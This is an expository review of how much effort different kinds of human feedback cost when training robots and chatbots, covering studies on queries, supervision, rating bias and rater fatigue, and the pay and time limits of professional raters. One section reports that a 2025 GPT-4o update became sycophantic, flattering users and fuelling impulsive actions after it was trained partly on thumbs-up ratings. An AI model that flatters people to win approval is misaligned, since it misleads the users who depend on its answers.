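Error-related potentials appear only when a person notices the error. If the owner is looking at her phone when the robot chips a plate, her brain produces no such signal, *p* stays low and the robot receives a high reward. The decoder cannot distinguish distraction from approval unless another sensor tracks her attention. She therefore does not have to answer, but she still has to watch, which is also a large part of the effort of giving a rating.

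Software also has to work out what a reaction refers to. In an EEG experiment, researchers know when the robot's mistake began and can cut the recording at that point. A robot in a kitchen may do several things within a few seconds, so with a delay of five to seven seconds, the software could link the owner's annoyance about a plate to the way the robot picked up a spoon. The same problem occurs in text over longer periods. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* assigns each complaint to the latest answer, but acknowledges that a user may be objecting to an earlier one.

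Implicit feedback also requires people to let a system observe them, which can reduce their privacy. A webcam that tracks their eyes can record the room behind them, and chat logs may contain medical or financial details. Some people may start to manage their reactions once they know a system is learning from them, as some social media users do when they skip posts on purpose. Giving feedback then takes effort again, and a decoder trained on spontaneous reactions may interpret it incorrectly.

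### Does implicit feedback suit long sessions?

Metz and colleagues claim that implicit feedback reduces people's mental effort, but researchers have rarely tested this. Kim, Shin and Lee write that explicit feedback imposes a "substantial cognitive load", but neither of the two EEG studies measured participants' workload.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues measured workload by giving people NASA-TLX after each task. Watching scored lower than controlling the robot or game on nearly every scale. This is only weak evidence that implicit feedback spares people effort, because the study compared watching with demonstrating, not with watching and then pressing a button. Everyone also did the watching tasks first, and each task lasted only two to five minutes. Even in that time, some participants found watching the lander and Flappy Bird "boring", and the researchers suspect that low engagement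 weakened the brain signals. A low workload score may therefore mean that the observer has stopped paying attention, which matters more in longer sessions.

The claim is much more convincing for traces of ordinary use, because logging a programmer's decisions adds no work however long she continues. She may still get tired, and her reactions may then become less informative, but giving feedback isn't the cause. To test this, researchers could have people do the same work for several hours with silent logging, with occasional requests for ratings, and with neither, and compare their workload. For brain signals, they would need to compare a group wearing the cap with a group pressing a button, both watching the same robot for as long as its training takes.

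## Asked or unasked: answering queries against volunteering feedback

Answering a query can be easier than volunteering feedback because the person doesn't have to notice the problem herself, but the query can interrupt her or come after she has forgotten the details. Suppose a household robot is putting away glasses, and its owner wants the wine glasses on a separate shelf. To volunteer this, she has to see the robot reach for the wrong shelf and realize that it doesn't know her rule. If the robot asks where the wine glasses go, she needs to do neither. But she may be on the phone when the robot asks, or it may ask an hour later, when she has forgotten which glasses were on the table.

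| Part of the effort | Volunteering | Answering a query |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for a moment worth commenting on | Continuous | None, if the system asks whenever it should |
| Working out what the system does not know | Falls on the person | Falls mostly on the system |
| Being interrupted | Slight, since the person picks the moment | Depends on when and how often the system asks |
| Recalling the context | Slight, if the person speaks up at once | Slight during the activity, greater afterwards |
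| Giving the feedback | Depends on what the person chooses to give | Depends on what the system asks for |

The time people take to answer a query varies a great deal. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, timed 18 people as they answered questions from Simon, a humanoid robot. The participants had just taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink by guiding its arm.

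| Simon's question | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this movement right? (Simon acts it out) | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Does this detail matter? (such as the angle of the bottle) | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |
| Can you show me how to do it from here? | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |

A request for a demonstration is also a query, and answering it took about seven times as long as answering a yes-or-no question about a movement. For the yes-or-no question, people spent three seconds judging the movement, but they first had to watch it for 14 seconds. Short answers also left out details. One participant said yes to a question and later explained in the survey that "that would only work for a full box of cereal". Some participants had doubted that the robot would understand a longer reply.

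### Working out what the robot does not know

An earlier experiment with the same robot shows how hard it is to teach without being asked. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach Simon four concepts made from pairs of coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher arranged two shapes and told Simon whether they made a house, or tested it by asking. With 24 shapes there were 24 × 23 = 552 possible arrangements. Each person taught in four modes:

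- **No questions.** The teacher chose every example.
- **A question every turn.** After each example, Simon asked the teacher to swap one of the two shapes for another.
- **Questions under set conditions.** Simon asked only after an example that had taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible arrangements would teach it nothing.
- **Questions on request.** Simon asked only when the teacher invited a question.

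When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Simon learned significantly more accurately, and from fewer examples, in the three modes with questions, which did not differ significantly from one another. People who taught without questions also overestimated how much Simon had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too early. With questions, they underestimated it and carried on after Simon had finished learning, so the sessions were not significantly shorter.

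Ratings of difficulty did not differ significantly between the modes. One participant found constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think", but others complained of being bombarded or sidelined. When questions followed set conditions, some people couldn't see why Simon asked when it did. Questions on request drew the fewest complaints, mainly that inviting them took time and was easy to forget. When people had to choose between set conditions and questions on request, a third preferred set conditions, which they found less effort and more balanced. The other two thirds preferred to decide for themselves when Simon could ask.

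The gap in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because everyone taught without questions first and so had more practice by the time Simon began asking. Each mode also always used the same concept, and many participants based their difficulty ratings on how intuitive the concept seemed. Still, people plausibly lose track of which of the 552 arrangements they have covered, which a robot can avoid by keeping a list.

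The researchers told participants they could ignore Simon's questions, and some did. Cakmak and colleagues expected people to answer more readily when Simon asked less often, but participants answered the largest share of questions when it asked every turn. Simon could request only one new shape at a time, so it sometimes had to request an intermediate arrangement that taught it nothing. These pointless requests were more common in the modes with fewer questions. When Simon asked under set conditions, they made up most of the questions that people declined. Some teachers tested Simon on the arrangement it had asked about and found that it already knew the answer. A poor question therefore takes the teacher some effort even if she refuses to answer it.

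### The same facts, volunteered or requested

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these burdens separately. Eighteen people wore smart glasses that showed a household robot what they were looking at. They unpacked everyday objects in a laboratory arranged as a home and told the robot who owned each object, what it was for and where it belonged. Each person did this in three ways, in a counterbalanced order: volunteering facts while tidying, answering the robot's questions after tidying, and answering them while tidying. The robot looked for the same information in both question conditions and asked at most three questions per object.

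| Average score (1–7, higher means more burden) | Volunteering | Questions afterwards | Questions during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (raw NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot lacked | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall the context | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| *People who ranked it first* | *2* | *5* | *11* |

The clearest result is that the robot's questions reduced the burden of working out what it lacked. In interviews, people said they had not known what kind of knowledge the robot needed. One said he would hardly have mentioned what a laptop was for, or where it usually stood, unless the robot had asked. Questions did not remove all the uncertainty, though. Another participant wondered afterwards whether the robot hadn't asked about some things because they were unimportant or because it had overlooked them.

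People had to recall the most when the questions came after tidying. One participant went back to the table to look at an object before answering. The recall result rests on a single questionnaire item, because the three items meant to measure recall together were almost unrelated to each other. Those later questions also came in a batch, away from the table, so the delay may not have been the only cause.

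The evidence on interruption is weaker still. Questions during the task scored highest, but the difference across all three conditions was not significant (*p* = 0.096). Only a direct comparison with questions afterwards was significant, and only barely (*p* = 0.046). Part of the difference may come from a slow prototype, since one participant had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. Some people who noticed the interruptions preferred them anyway, because a pause of a few seconds saved them from remembering things later.

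Overall workload hardly differed (*p* = 0.55). Queries may have added as much effort as they saved, or NASA-TLX may not have been sensitive enough to detect a saving. None of its six scales specifically covers guessing what a learner needs, and with 18 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. The study therefore supports the claim that queries spare people a particular kind of work, but does not establish whether they make teaching easier overall. It also concerned facts about objects rather than a reward, and Hu and colleagues did not check how accurate or complete those facts were.

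Jumping between unrelated questions could make recall harder, because each one needs a new context. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that questions chosen only for the learner's benefit can slow teachers down or cause mistakes. In a test with 26 people, a robot that balanced what it needed to learn against the flow of the questions offered a good compromise.

### Watching for the right moment

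The volunteers in the tidying study could speak whenever they liked and had no robot to watch, whereas someone supervising a working robot has to catch its mistakes as they happen. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of deciding when a supervisor should take over the controls. In all four, the robot learns by copying what the supervisor does during these interventions. This is imitation learning, which has no reward model, but the supervisor's task is the same as in any other correction by demonstration.

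- **HG-DAgger** leaves the timing to the person, who watches the robot and decides when to take over and when to hand back control.
- **SafeDAgger** asks for help when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount.
- **LazyDAgger** uses the same kind of prediction to ask, but returns control only once the robot's proposed actions closely match the person's. This leads to fewer and longer interventions.
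- **ThriftyDAgger** asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when the robot estimates that it is likely to fail. The person sets a target for how often it should ask.

Ten people used each method to supervise three simulated robots, which had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. When using the three methods in which the robot asked for help, people played a card-matching game until a chime signaled a request. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots continuously. Each condition lasted 350 steps.

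| Method | Who chose the moment | Interventions | Steps steered by the person | Successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

At the end, participants rated the mental demand and frustration of each condition from 1 to 5. Both ratings were significantly higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than for the other two conditions. Letting the robot decide when to ask for help therefore made supervision easier only if it asked sparingly. With SafeDAgger, the robot asked for help about twice as often as with LazyDAgger, sometimes in what felt to participants like the same situation, and they found this frustrating.

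The ratings for HG-DAgger are difficult to compare with the rest because it was tested without the card game. A second task usually adds load, yet people found HG-DAgger harder without one, which suggests that watching three robots is demanding. But the game may also have been a welcome break, and losing one's place in a game is a different frustration from missing a robot's mistake. Giving every condition the same game would not entirely solve the problem, because nobody can play cards properly while watching three robots, and being unable to do anything else is part of the burden of volunteering feedback.

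ThriftyDAgger left people free to play the card game for about 260 seconds, and SafeDAgger for about 165. Assuming they played whenever they weren't steering, they found 7.6 pairs a minute with ThriftyDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 6.4 with SafeDAgger, so most of ThriftyDAgger's advantage in the game came from the extra time. LazyDAgger interrupted people less than half as often as SafeDAgger did, but they played at almost the same pace with both. In this study, frequent interruptions affected people's frustration much more than their speed.

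A person who is paying attention can evidently choose quite well when to step in, and much better than a crude rule can. In a separate experiment, a human supervisor trained a single simulated robot for 10,000 steps with each method. The robot then succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 57 after HG-DAgger, which lets the supervisor choose the moments. This difference does not by itself show that robots choose better moments than people, because the supervisor had steered for about 4,150 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 1,700 with HG-DAgger, more than twice as much demonstration. With SafeDAgger, which relies on a cruder rule, about 1,540 steps of steering led to 24 successes.

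### A formula for the supervisor's burden

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is the number of interventions, *I* is the average number of steps the person steers in each, and *L* is the delay from switching to the robot and back, also in steps. The delay covers putting down other work, taking the controls and finding out what the robot is doing.

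Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, show why the delay matters with an example in which a supervisor steers for 20 steps in total and each switch, in either direction, takes five steps. If she steers for two steps at a time, she needs ten interventions and spends 120 steps helping, including the switches, compared with two interventions and 40 steps if she steers for ten at a time.

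The same calculation works for the study with three robots. *C* × *I* is the total number of steps steered, and if *L* is assumed to be 10, the results are:

| Method | Switching (*C* × *L*) | Steering (*C* × *I*) | Burden *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 106 | 198 | 304 |
| SafeDAgger | 221 | 234 | 455 |
| LazyDAgger | 100 | 220 | 320 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 79 | 179 | 258 |

People rated HG-DAgger as more demanding and more frustrating than LazyDAgger, although the formula gives HG-DAgger the lower burden for any delay below about 36 steps. The ratings and the formula disagree because the formula has no term for watching, which is the main effort in volunteering feedback.

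A simple repair is to add the number of steps *W* that the person spends watching without steering, multiplied by a weight *w*:

*B*′ = *C* × (*L* + *I*) + *w* × *W*.

With HG-DAgger, people steered for 198 of the 350 steps and watched for the other 152. With the other methods, people played cards instead of watching, so *W* is zero. If a step of watching is as tiring as a step of steering (*w* = 1), HG-DAgger's burden rises to 456, about the same as SafeDAgger's. That match depends on the assumed delay and weight, but the change in ranking is more robust. With a delay of 10, HG-DAgger becomes more of a burden than LazyDAgger once a step of watching counts for just over a tenth of a step of steering.

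Clock time shows the same pattern. HG-DAgger required people's attention for all 793 seconds of the session, although they were steering for only 533, while ThriftyDAgger required it for 365 seconds. Part of the gap arose because the software took longer to draw all three robots at once.

The effort of watching for mistakes will depend on the job. One slow robot is easier to watch than three fast ones. The added effort may be close to zero when the person is already paying attention for another reason. A chatbot user, for example, reads the answer to find out what it says, so noticing a mistake takes little extra effort. The case against volunteered feedback is therefore much stronger for a robot working alone in the next room than for a chatbot.

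### Requests that become rarer

A robot that asks for help according to a fixed rule may keep asking about situations it has already mastered. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to prevent this by training a model to predict when an expert would step in. The model learns to score robot actions +1 if they differ from the expert's by more than a set margin, and to score the expert's own actions −1. The robot asks for help when the predicted score is high. As its actions come to match the expert's, the scores fall and it asks less often.

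Cai and colleagues tested the method, called AIM, on a simulated car in heavy traffic. They measured effort as the number of steps that involved the expert, including those spent only watching, and limited it to 2,000. The car trained with AIM completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. Counting the watching makes a large difference for another method that lets the expert decide when to step in, because the expert steered for only about 400 steps but had to monitor all 2,000.

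The burden formula leaves out watching, while this measure includes watching but leaves out the effort of switching attention. This didn't matter in the experiment because the "experts" were trained neural networks, which don't need time to look around before they take the wheel. AIM asked for help mainly near hazards such as traffic cones and roadblocks, where help is informative for the car but a person who was reading an email a second earlier would be poorly prepared to take over. A robot arm can stop and wait for her, but a car in traffic often can't. The results are good evidence that requests can become rarer as a robot improves, but much weaker evidence that human supervisors would find the work easier.

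### What volunteers leave out

Volunteering also changes what the system learns about, because the effort involved affects what people choose to comment on.

In the second experiment with Simon, for example, the robot acted out a valid way of pouring cereal that was unlike anything the participants had demonstrated. Cakmak and Thomaz think people avoided it because the robot's arm was hard to guide in that area. A system trained only on those demonstrations could wrongly infer that people disliked this way of pouring. People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, such as the purpose of a laptop. And they miss gaps in what they have taught, as most of Simon's teachers did when it asked no questions.

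The main problem with ratings is that some users are more willing to give them than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 satisfy the user and 100 do not. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the system receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. A developer who treated these as a random sample would conclude that 47% of the answers were satisfactory, when the true figure is 90%. The developer could correct for the difference in willingness to rate if they knew it, but they cannot work it out from the ratings alone.

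Silence is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the person approves, that she isn't looking, or that she is too tired to object. Suppose one in ten of the household robot's actions is wrong. When the owner is watching, she objects to 90% of the mistakes and never to a correct action. The chance that an action was wrong although she said nothing depends on how often she watches:

| Share of actions she watches | Chance that an action was wrong, given her silence |
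|---|---|
| All | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| A tenth | 9.2% |

If a person watches everything a robot does, her silence is strong evidence that she approves. If she watches only a tenth of the time, her silence barely changes the chance that the robot made a mistake, which was 10% to begin with. If she objects less often towards the end of a long session, the robot may appear to have improved when she has only stopped paying attention.

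Queries reduce this ambiguity because the system can record when it asked and got no answer. Some ambiguity remains because people choose which questions to answer, and Simon's teachers often had a good reason for ignoring one. A system that relies only on queries also misses mistakes it makes with high confidence. A robot with high confidence that all glasses belong on the same shelf will never ask about the wine glasses, so its owner still needs a way to bring them up. The smart-glasses system accepts volunteered facts as well as answers.

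### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots make it very easy to volunteer feedback, since the user has already read the answer and can rate it with one click. Yet only about 1–3% of users leave a rating. Low effort is evidently not enough to make people volunteer feedback, perhaps because they gain so little from it.

Developers use these ratings nonetheless. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal,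 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

This account does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem, because the update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI called its assessment an early one. It also does not show that the problem arose because people volunteered their ratings, since a paid rater choosing between two answers may also prefer the more flattering one. Self-selection could have added to the bias if users who enjoyed the flattery clicked thumbs-up while those who found it hollow moved on without rating, but OpenAI published no data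 that would settle this.

The ratings also made the problem harder to detect. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at measures such as their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much they use it. The results for this update looked good, as expected if users liked the agreeable answers for the same reason that training had produced them. Asking users to choose between two answers, which is reactive feedback, did not expose the problem either. Some expert testers, who spend far longer with each model than a user spends on a click, did report that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' signals and released the update, but later said this was the wrong decision.

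## Session length: how feedback changes as raters tire

A reward model learns as much from a rater's last answers of the day as from the first. Over a long session, feedback can change because raters get better at the task, lose concentration, take shortcuts or judge by a different standard.

| Change | Usual trace | What else could explain the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice:** the rater becomes faster | Shorter response times with no more errors | Easier items later in the session |
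| **Lapses:** attention fails for a moment | Failed checks on easy items, at scattered points | Badly written checks |
| **Satisficing:** the rater settles for an answer that is just good enough | Short response times, runs of identical labels, generic comments | Several similar items in a row |
| **Drift:** the rater's standard changes | Disagreement with the rater's own earlier answers, mostly in one direction | A better understanding of the task |

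Response time alone can't distinguish practice from satisficing, because both make a rater faster. Companies and researchers therefore hide checks among the ordinary items, such as a chatbot answer that ignores the question. A rater who is faster through practice still catches these, but one who has stopped reading misses them. Easy checks won't reveal drift in a rater's standards, though, because a rater whose standards have shifted will still mark an answer that ignores the question as bad.

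Researchers can detect drift by showing a rater the same items twice. Suppose the household robot's owner watches 100 short videos in the morning and gives 60 of them a thumbs-up. She watches the same videos in the evening and changes 14 of her ratings. Tiredness could explain this if she guessed on 28 videos, since about half of her guesses would differ from her morning ratings. But about eight of those changes would be from thumbs-up to thumbs-down and six the other way, because she approved more videos in the morning. If 12 of the 14 changes are from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, she has probably become more lenient.

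If raters become more lenient as they tire, their comparisons should suffer less than their ratings of single items. In the evening, the owner may approve two mediocre videos that she rejected in the morning, but still prefer the same one of the two. A tired rater can take other shortcuts when comparing, however, such as always picking the longer answer or the one on the left.

### Runs of identical labels

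Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, 2026) looked for several of these traces in the work of three students. The students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, then worked through seven batches of 500, while software logged the time of every label.

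| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Average run of identical labels | 1.4–1.5 (training) | 1.7–1.9 (batches 6 and 7) |
| Agreement between students (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.92 (batch 1) | 0.60 (batch 7) |
| Median time between labels | About 20 s (training) | Under 9 s (batch 6) |

Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs of identical labels as a sign of "autopilot", in which a person repeats a label without thinking. The increase in run length was clear for two of the three students. Runs of five or more became more common from batch 5 onwards, and agreement fell most sharply between batches 4 and 5, from 0.82 to 0.64.

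The runs were still short, however. If tweets come in random order and a student gives label *i* to a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of them, the average run in a long sequence is

1 / (1 − Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*²).

In the finished data set, about 41% of tweets were negative, 42% neutral and 15% positive, so chance alone would produce runs averaging about 1.6. Runs of 1.7 to 1.9 are only slightly longer. Drift could also lengthen them. A student who considered every tweet carefully but had come to label 60% as neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average runs of 1.85. This is plausible because most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

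The faster pace looks more like practice than carelessness. Speed increased most between batches 1 and 2, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped sharply only after the pace had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets where the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. A simpler explanation is that the students sometimes worked together. To label the same tweet within a minute 901 times, they must have been working at the same time and pace, perhaps in the same room, where they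 could have discussed difficult cases. The paper describes their work as independent, but if they did confer, agreement may have fallen partly because they stopped conferring.

The study also covers ten weeks, from 14 March to 24 May, rather than one long session. At nine seconds a tweet, a batch of 500 takes only 75 minutes. Batch 5 coincided with assignment deadlines and batch 7 with preparation for the end of the semester, so coursework may have mattered more than tiredness from labelling.

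Data from three students at one university can't show how quickly raters in general tire, and sorting tweets takes much less effort than comparing two long chatbot answers. The run-length method applies to such comparisons better than the numbers do, and may even work better for them than for tweets. If software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, an attentive rater's choices of side should have an average run of 2, however good the answers are. Much longer runs would suggest that the rater is favouring one side.

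### Hourly losses in quality

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, gives hourly figures for three ways of judging pairs of AI answers. Fifteen professional annotators worked in groups of five. One group simply picked the better answer, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to record doubt as well as preference. For each answer, annotators in the slider group set a degree of support μ and a degree of opposition ν, which could not add up to more than 1. The remainder was their hesitation:

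π = 1 − μ − ν.

An annotator with a clear preference for an answer might enter 0.8 for support and 0.1 for opposition, which leaves a hesitation of 0.1. An unsure annotator might enter 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves 0.5.

| | Picking the better answer | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality per hour | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Time per example | 45.2 s | 52.8 s | 38.1 s |
| Difficulty (1–10) | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

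Sliders are plausibly less tiring, because having to choose between two equally good answers can take a lot of thought. But Du doesn't define the loss of quality, or give a margin of error or the length of the sessions. Quality could mean annotators' agreement with their own earlier choices, which averaged 0.73 in the group that picked the better answer. If this fell by 0.08 an hour, it would reach 0.50, the level of a coin toss, in less than three hours. If each annotator in that group judged all 3,000 examples, however, each worked for about 38 hours, so the decline must have slowed or started again after breaks. The hourly figure means little unless we know which.

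Surprisingly, setting four sliders took seven seconds less than making one choice. With only five people in each group, one unusually fast or careful annotator could account for much of the difference. The figures are a good reason to test whether raters tire less when they can express doubt, but they are too weak to use for setting shift lengths.

*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulates a system that accounts for annotators' tiredness and mood when assigning them items. The simulated annotators made fewer errors with this system. But the simulation assumes that people begin to tire after 50 labels, that their fatigue rises with every 20 more, and that fatigue reduces their performance by 2% or 4%. It therefore provides no evidence about when real people tire.

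### Crowd workers who stayed accurate

Some people can repeat a task for months without getting noticeably worse. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of three or four minutes each.

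| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked answers sped up from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per item without becoming less accurate, as one would expect from practice. Writers became slightly more repetitive, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 82% to 78% for descriptions and from 61% to 54% for questions. About 7% of the workers who wrote descriptions and 2% of those who wrote questions satisficed by submitting phrases that would fit almost any image. Such phrases are usually true, so checking only for accuracy would miss them.

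Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers did only as much as they needed to get paid. In an experiment with 1,134 people, the software tracked each person's accuracy on hidden checks and generally rejected their work if their accuracy fell below a threshold. The threshold was 70% for some people and 96% for others. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, and the threshold had no significant effect on it. The strict threshold mainly made people leave. Of the 267 people who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%.

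These results, which cover both producing and judging, are strong evidence that repetition doesn't inevitably ruin quality. But they can't show whether people get worse during a day. Hata and colleagues tracked progress as a percentage of all the tasks a worker ever did, which mixes the beginnings and ends of many working days. A person who was careful every morning and careless every evening would look stable over nine months. The researchers also measured accuracy against other workers' majority votes, so they could have missed a change of standard that affected everyone.

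The workers also chose their own hours, and Hata and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped or taken a break whenever they felt tired. They contrast this with US Air Force research in which airmen's cognitive performance steadily deteriorated during long compulsory shifts.

### Breaks and sustained attention

People who are free to rest don't always rest long enough. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed after continuous work, recovered only partly and performed worse after their breaks. If raters make the same mistake, a company that lets them decide all their own breaks may get worse feedback than one that schedules breaks for them.

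How soon a person needs a break probably depends on the kind of feedback they give. In the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for up to two hours and reported when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. An owner who watches a fairly reliable robot for rare mistakes and volunteers corrections has a similar job. A rater who compares chatbot answers has to respond every minute or two, which may keep her alert for longer, although each response takes more thought.

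### Time limits and pay for professional raters

People who rate AI outputs for a living often have less control over their pace than the workers Hata and colleagues studied. Their work also varies widely. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared pairs of answers for the platform Outlier for about five hours a day over three days. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible replies. Each of these tasks combines judging with describing, so a shift limit based on only one might not suit the job.

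People who rated answers from Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had time limits of as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Annotators in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues took an average of seven minutes to choose between two long answers about a document. Three minutes may be enough for a short factual reply, but not for checking a long one against its sources.

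Some companies enforce the limits automatically. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recalls rating tasks that timed out and went to someone else if he took too long. He considers himself quick with a computer but writes that he "had to rush those tasks". This is one person's experience, but the problem seems to be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. More than half of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated time said it was often too short for accurate work. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, so the true share could be lower.

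Timers also make tiredness harder to detect. If everyone has to finish within three minutes, it is hard to tell from response times who has become more skilled and who has stopped reading. When a difficult item times out and goes to another rater, the person who finally answers it may have thought about it less than those who ran out of time.

Pay can encourage people to continue when they are tired. Workers in the US survey earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30% received any pay for that time. At the median wage, a person who works 29 paid hours and waits another eight without pay earns less than $12 an hour overall. Unpaid waiting gives workers a good reason to do as many tasks as they can when tasks are available.

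Sudden cancellations have a similar effect. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, workers wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, and each task took several hours. The project stopped without warning two days after she started. When the same company offered her a job rating chatbot conversations, she joined on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. She was as free to stop as the Mechanical Turk workers, but she was afraid that the work would disappear.

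Hourly rates vary widely even for similar work. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that general raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI outputs for Google, started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees, earned $20 or more. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* gives $28–32 for the first full-time super raters and $18–22 for those GlobalLogic later hired through other firms. Fraizer also reports that managers told one team its workload would rise, and that content moderators had to be 97% accurate. The experiment by Hata and colleagues suggests that such a target would not improve accuracy much, but would drive many people away if they could afford to leave.

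Workers and employers don't always agree on how much work a shift involves. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* summarises a Time report about people who labelled disturbing texts to train a ChatGPT filter. The workers said they went through 150 to 250 passages a day, while their employer, Sama, said it expected about 70 a shift. Distress is a separate reason to limit this kind of work, because a text can be easy to label but harmful to read.

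Raters can now save effort by having another AI model do the work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools. Raters may do this more because of pay than fatigue, but in both cases it makes low effort harder to detect with the usual methods. A chatbot can write varied comments and pass easy checks, so its answers may lack the long runs of the same answer or the generic phrases that are signs of a bored human.

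### How long each kind of feedback can last

No published experiment appears to have had the same people give several kinds of feedback until they were too tired to continue. The lunar lander and caption experiment was too short to tire people out that much. The study of a robot for users with paralysis stopped its comparisons at 30 minutes, so it can't show how long people could have continued or how soon free comments would have become tiring. Du compared three response formats, but used different people for each and did not report how long they worked without a break.

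Any session length recommended for a particular kind of feedback, such as an hour for comparisons or 20 minutes for demonstrations, is inferred from short tests, which show only how easy it feels to give that feedback at first.

An experiment could settle much of this for text as follows:

1. About 80 people come to a laboratory on four separate days. They practise beforehand, then spend one day each on thumbs ratings, comparisons, corrections and writing model answers. Equal numbers of people follow each order.
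2. Each session lasts up to four hours. The pay is the same per hour however much people finish, so they have no reason to rush, and anyone can leave early without losing money.
3. In every half hour, the software includes easy checks and 20 items from the first half hour. For corrections and model answers, independent experts score the text without knowing when in the session the person wrote it.
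4. Every ten minutes, people rate their mental effort. They also say when they would normally have stopped, but carry on if they are willing.
5. Half of the participants take a ten-minute break every hour, and the other half rest whenever they like.

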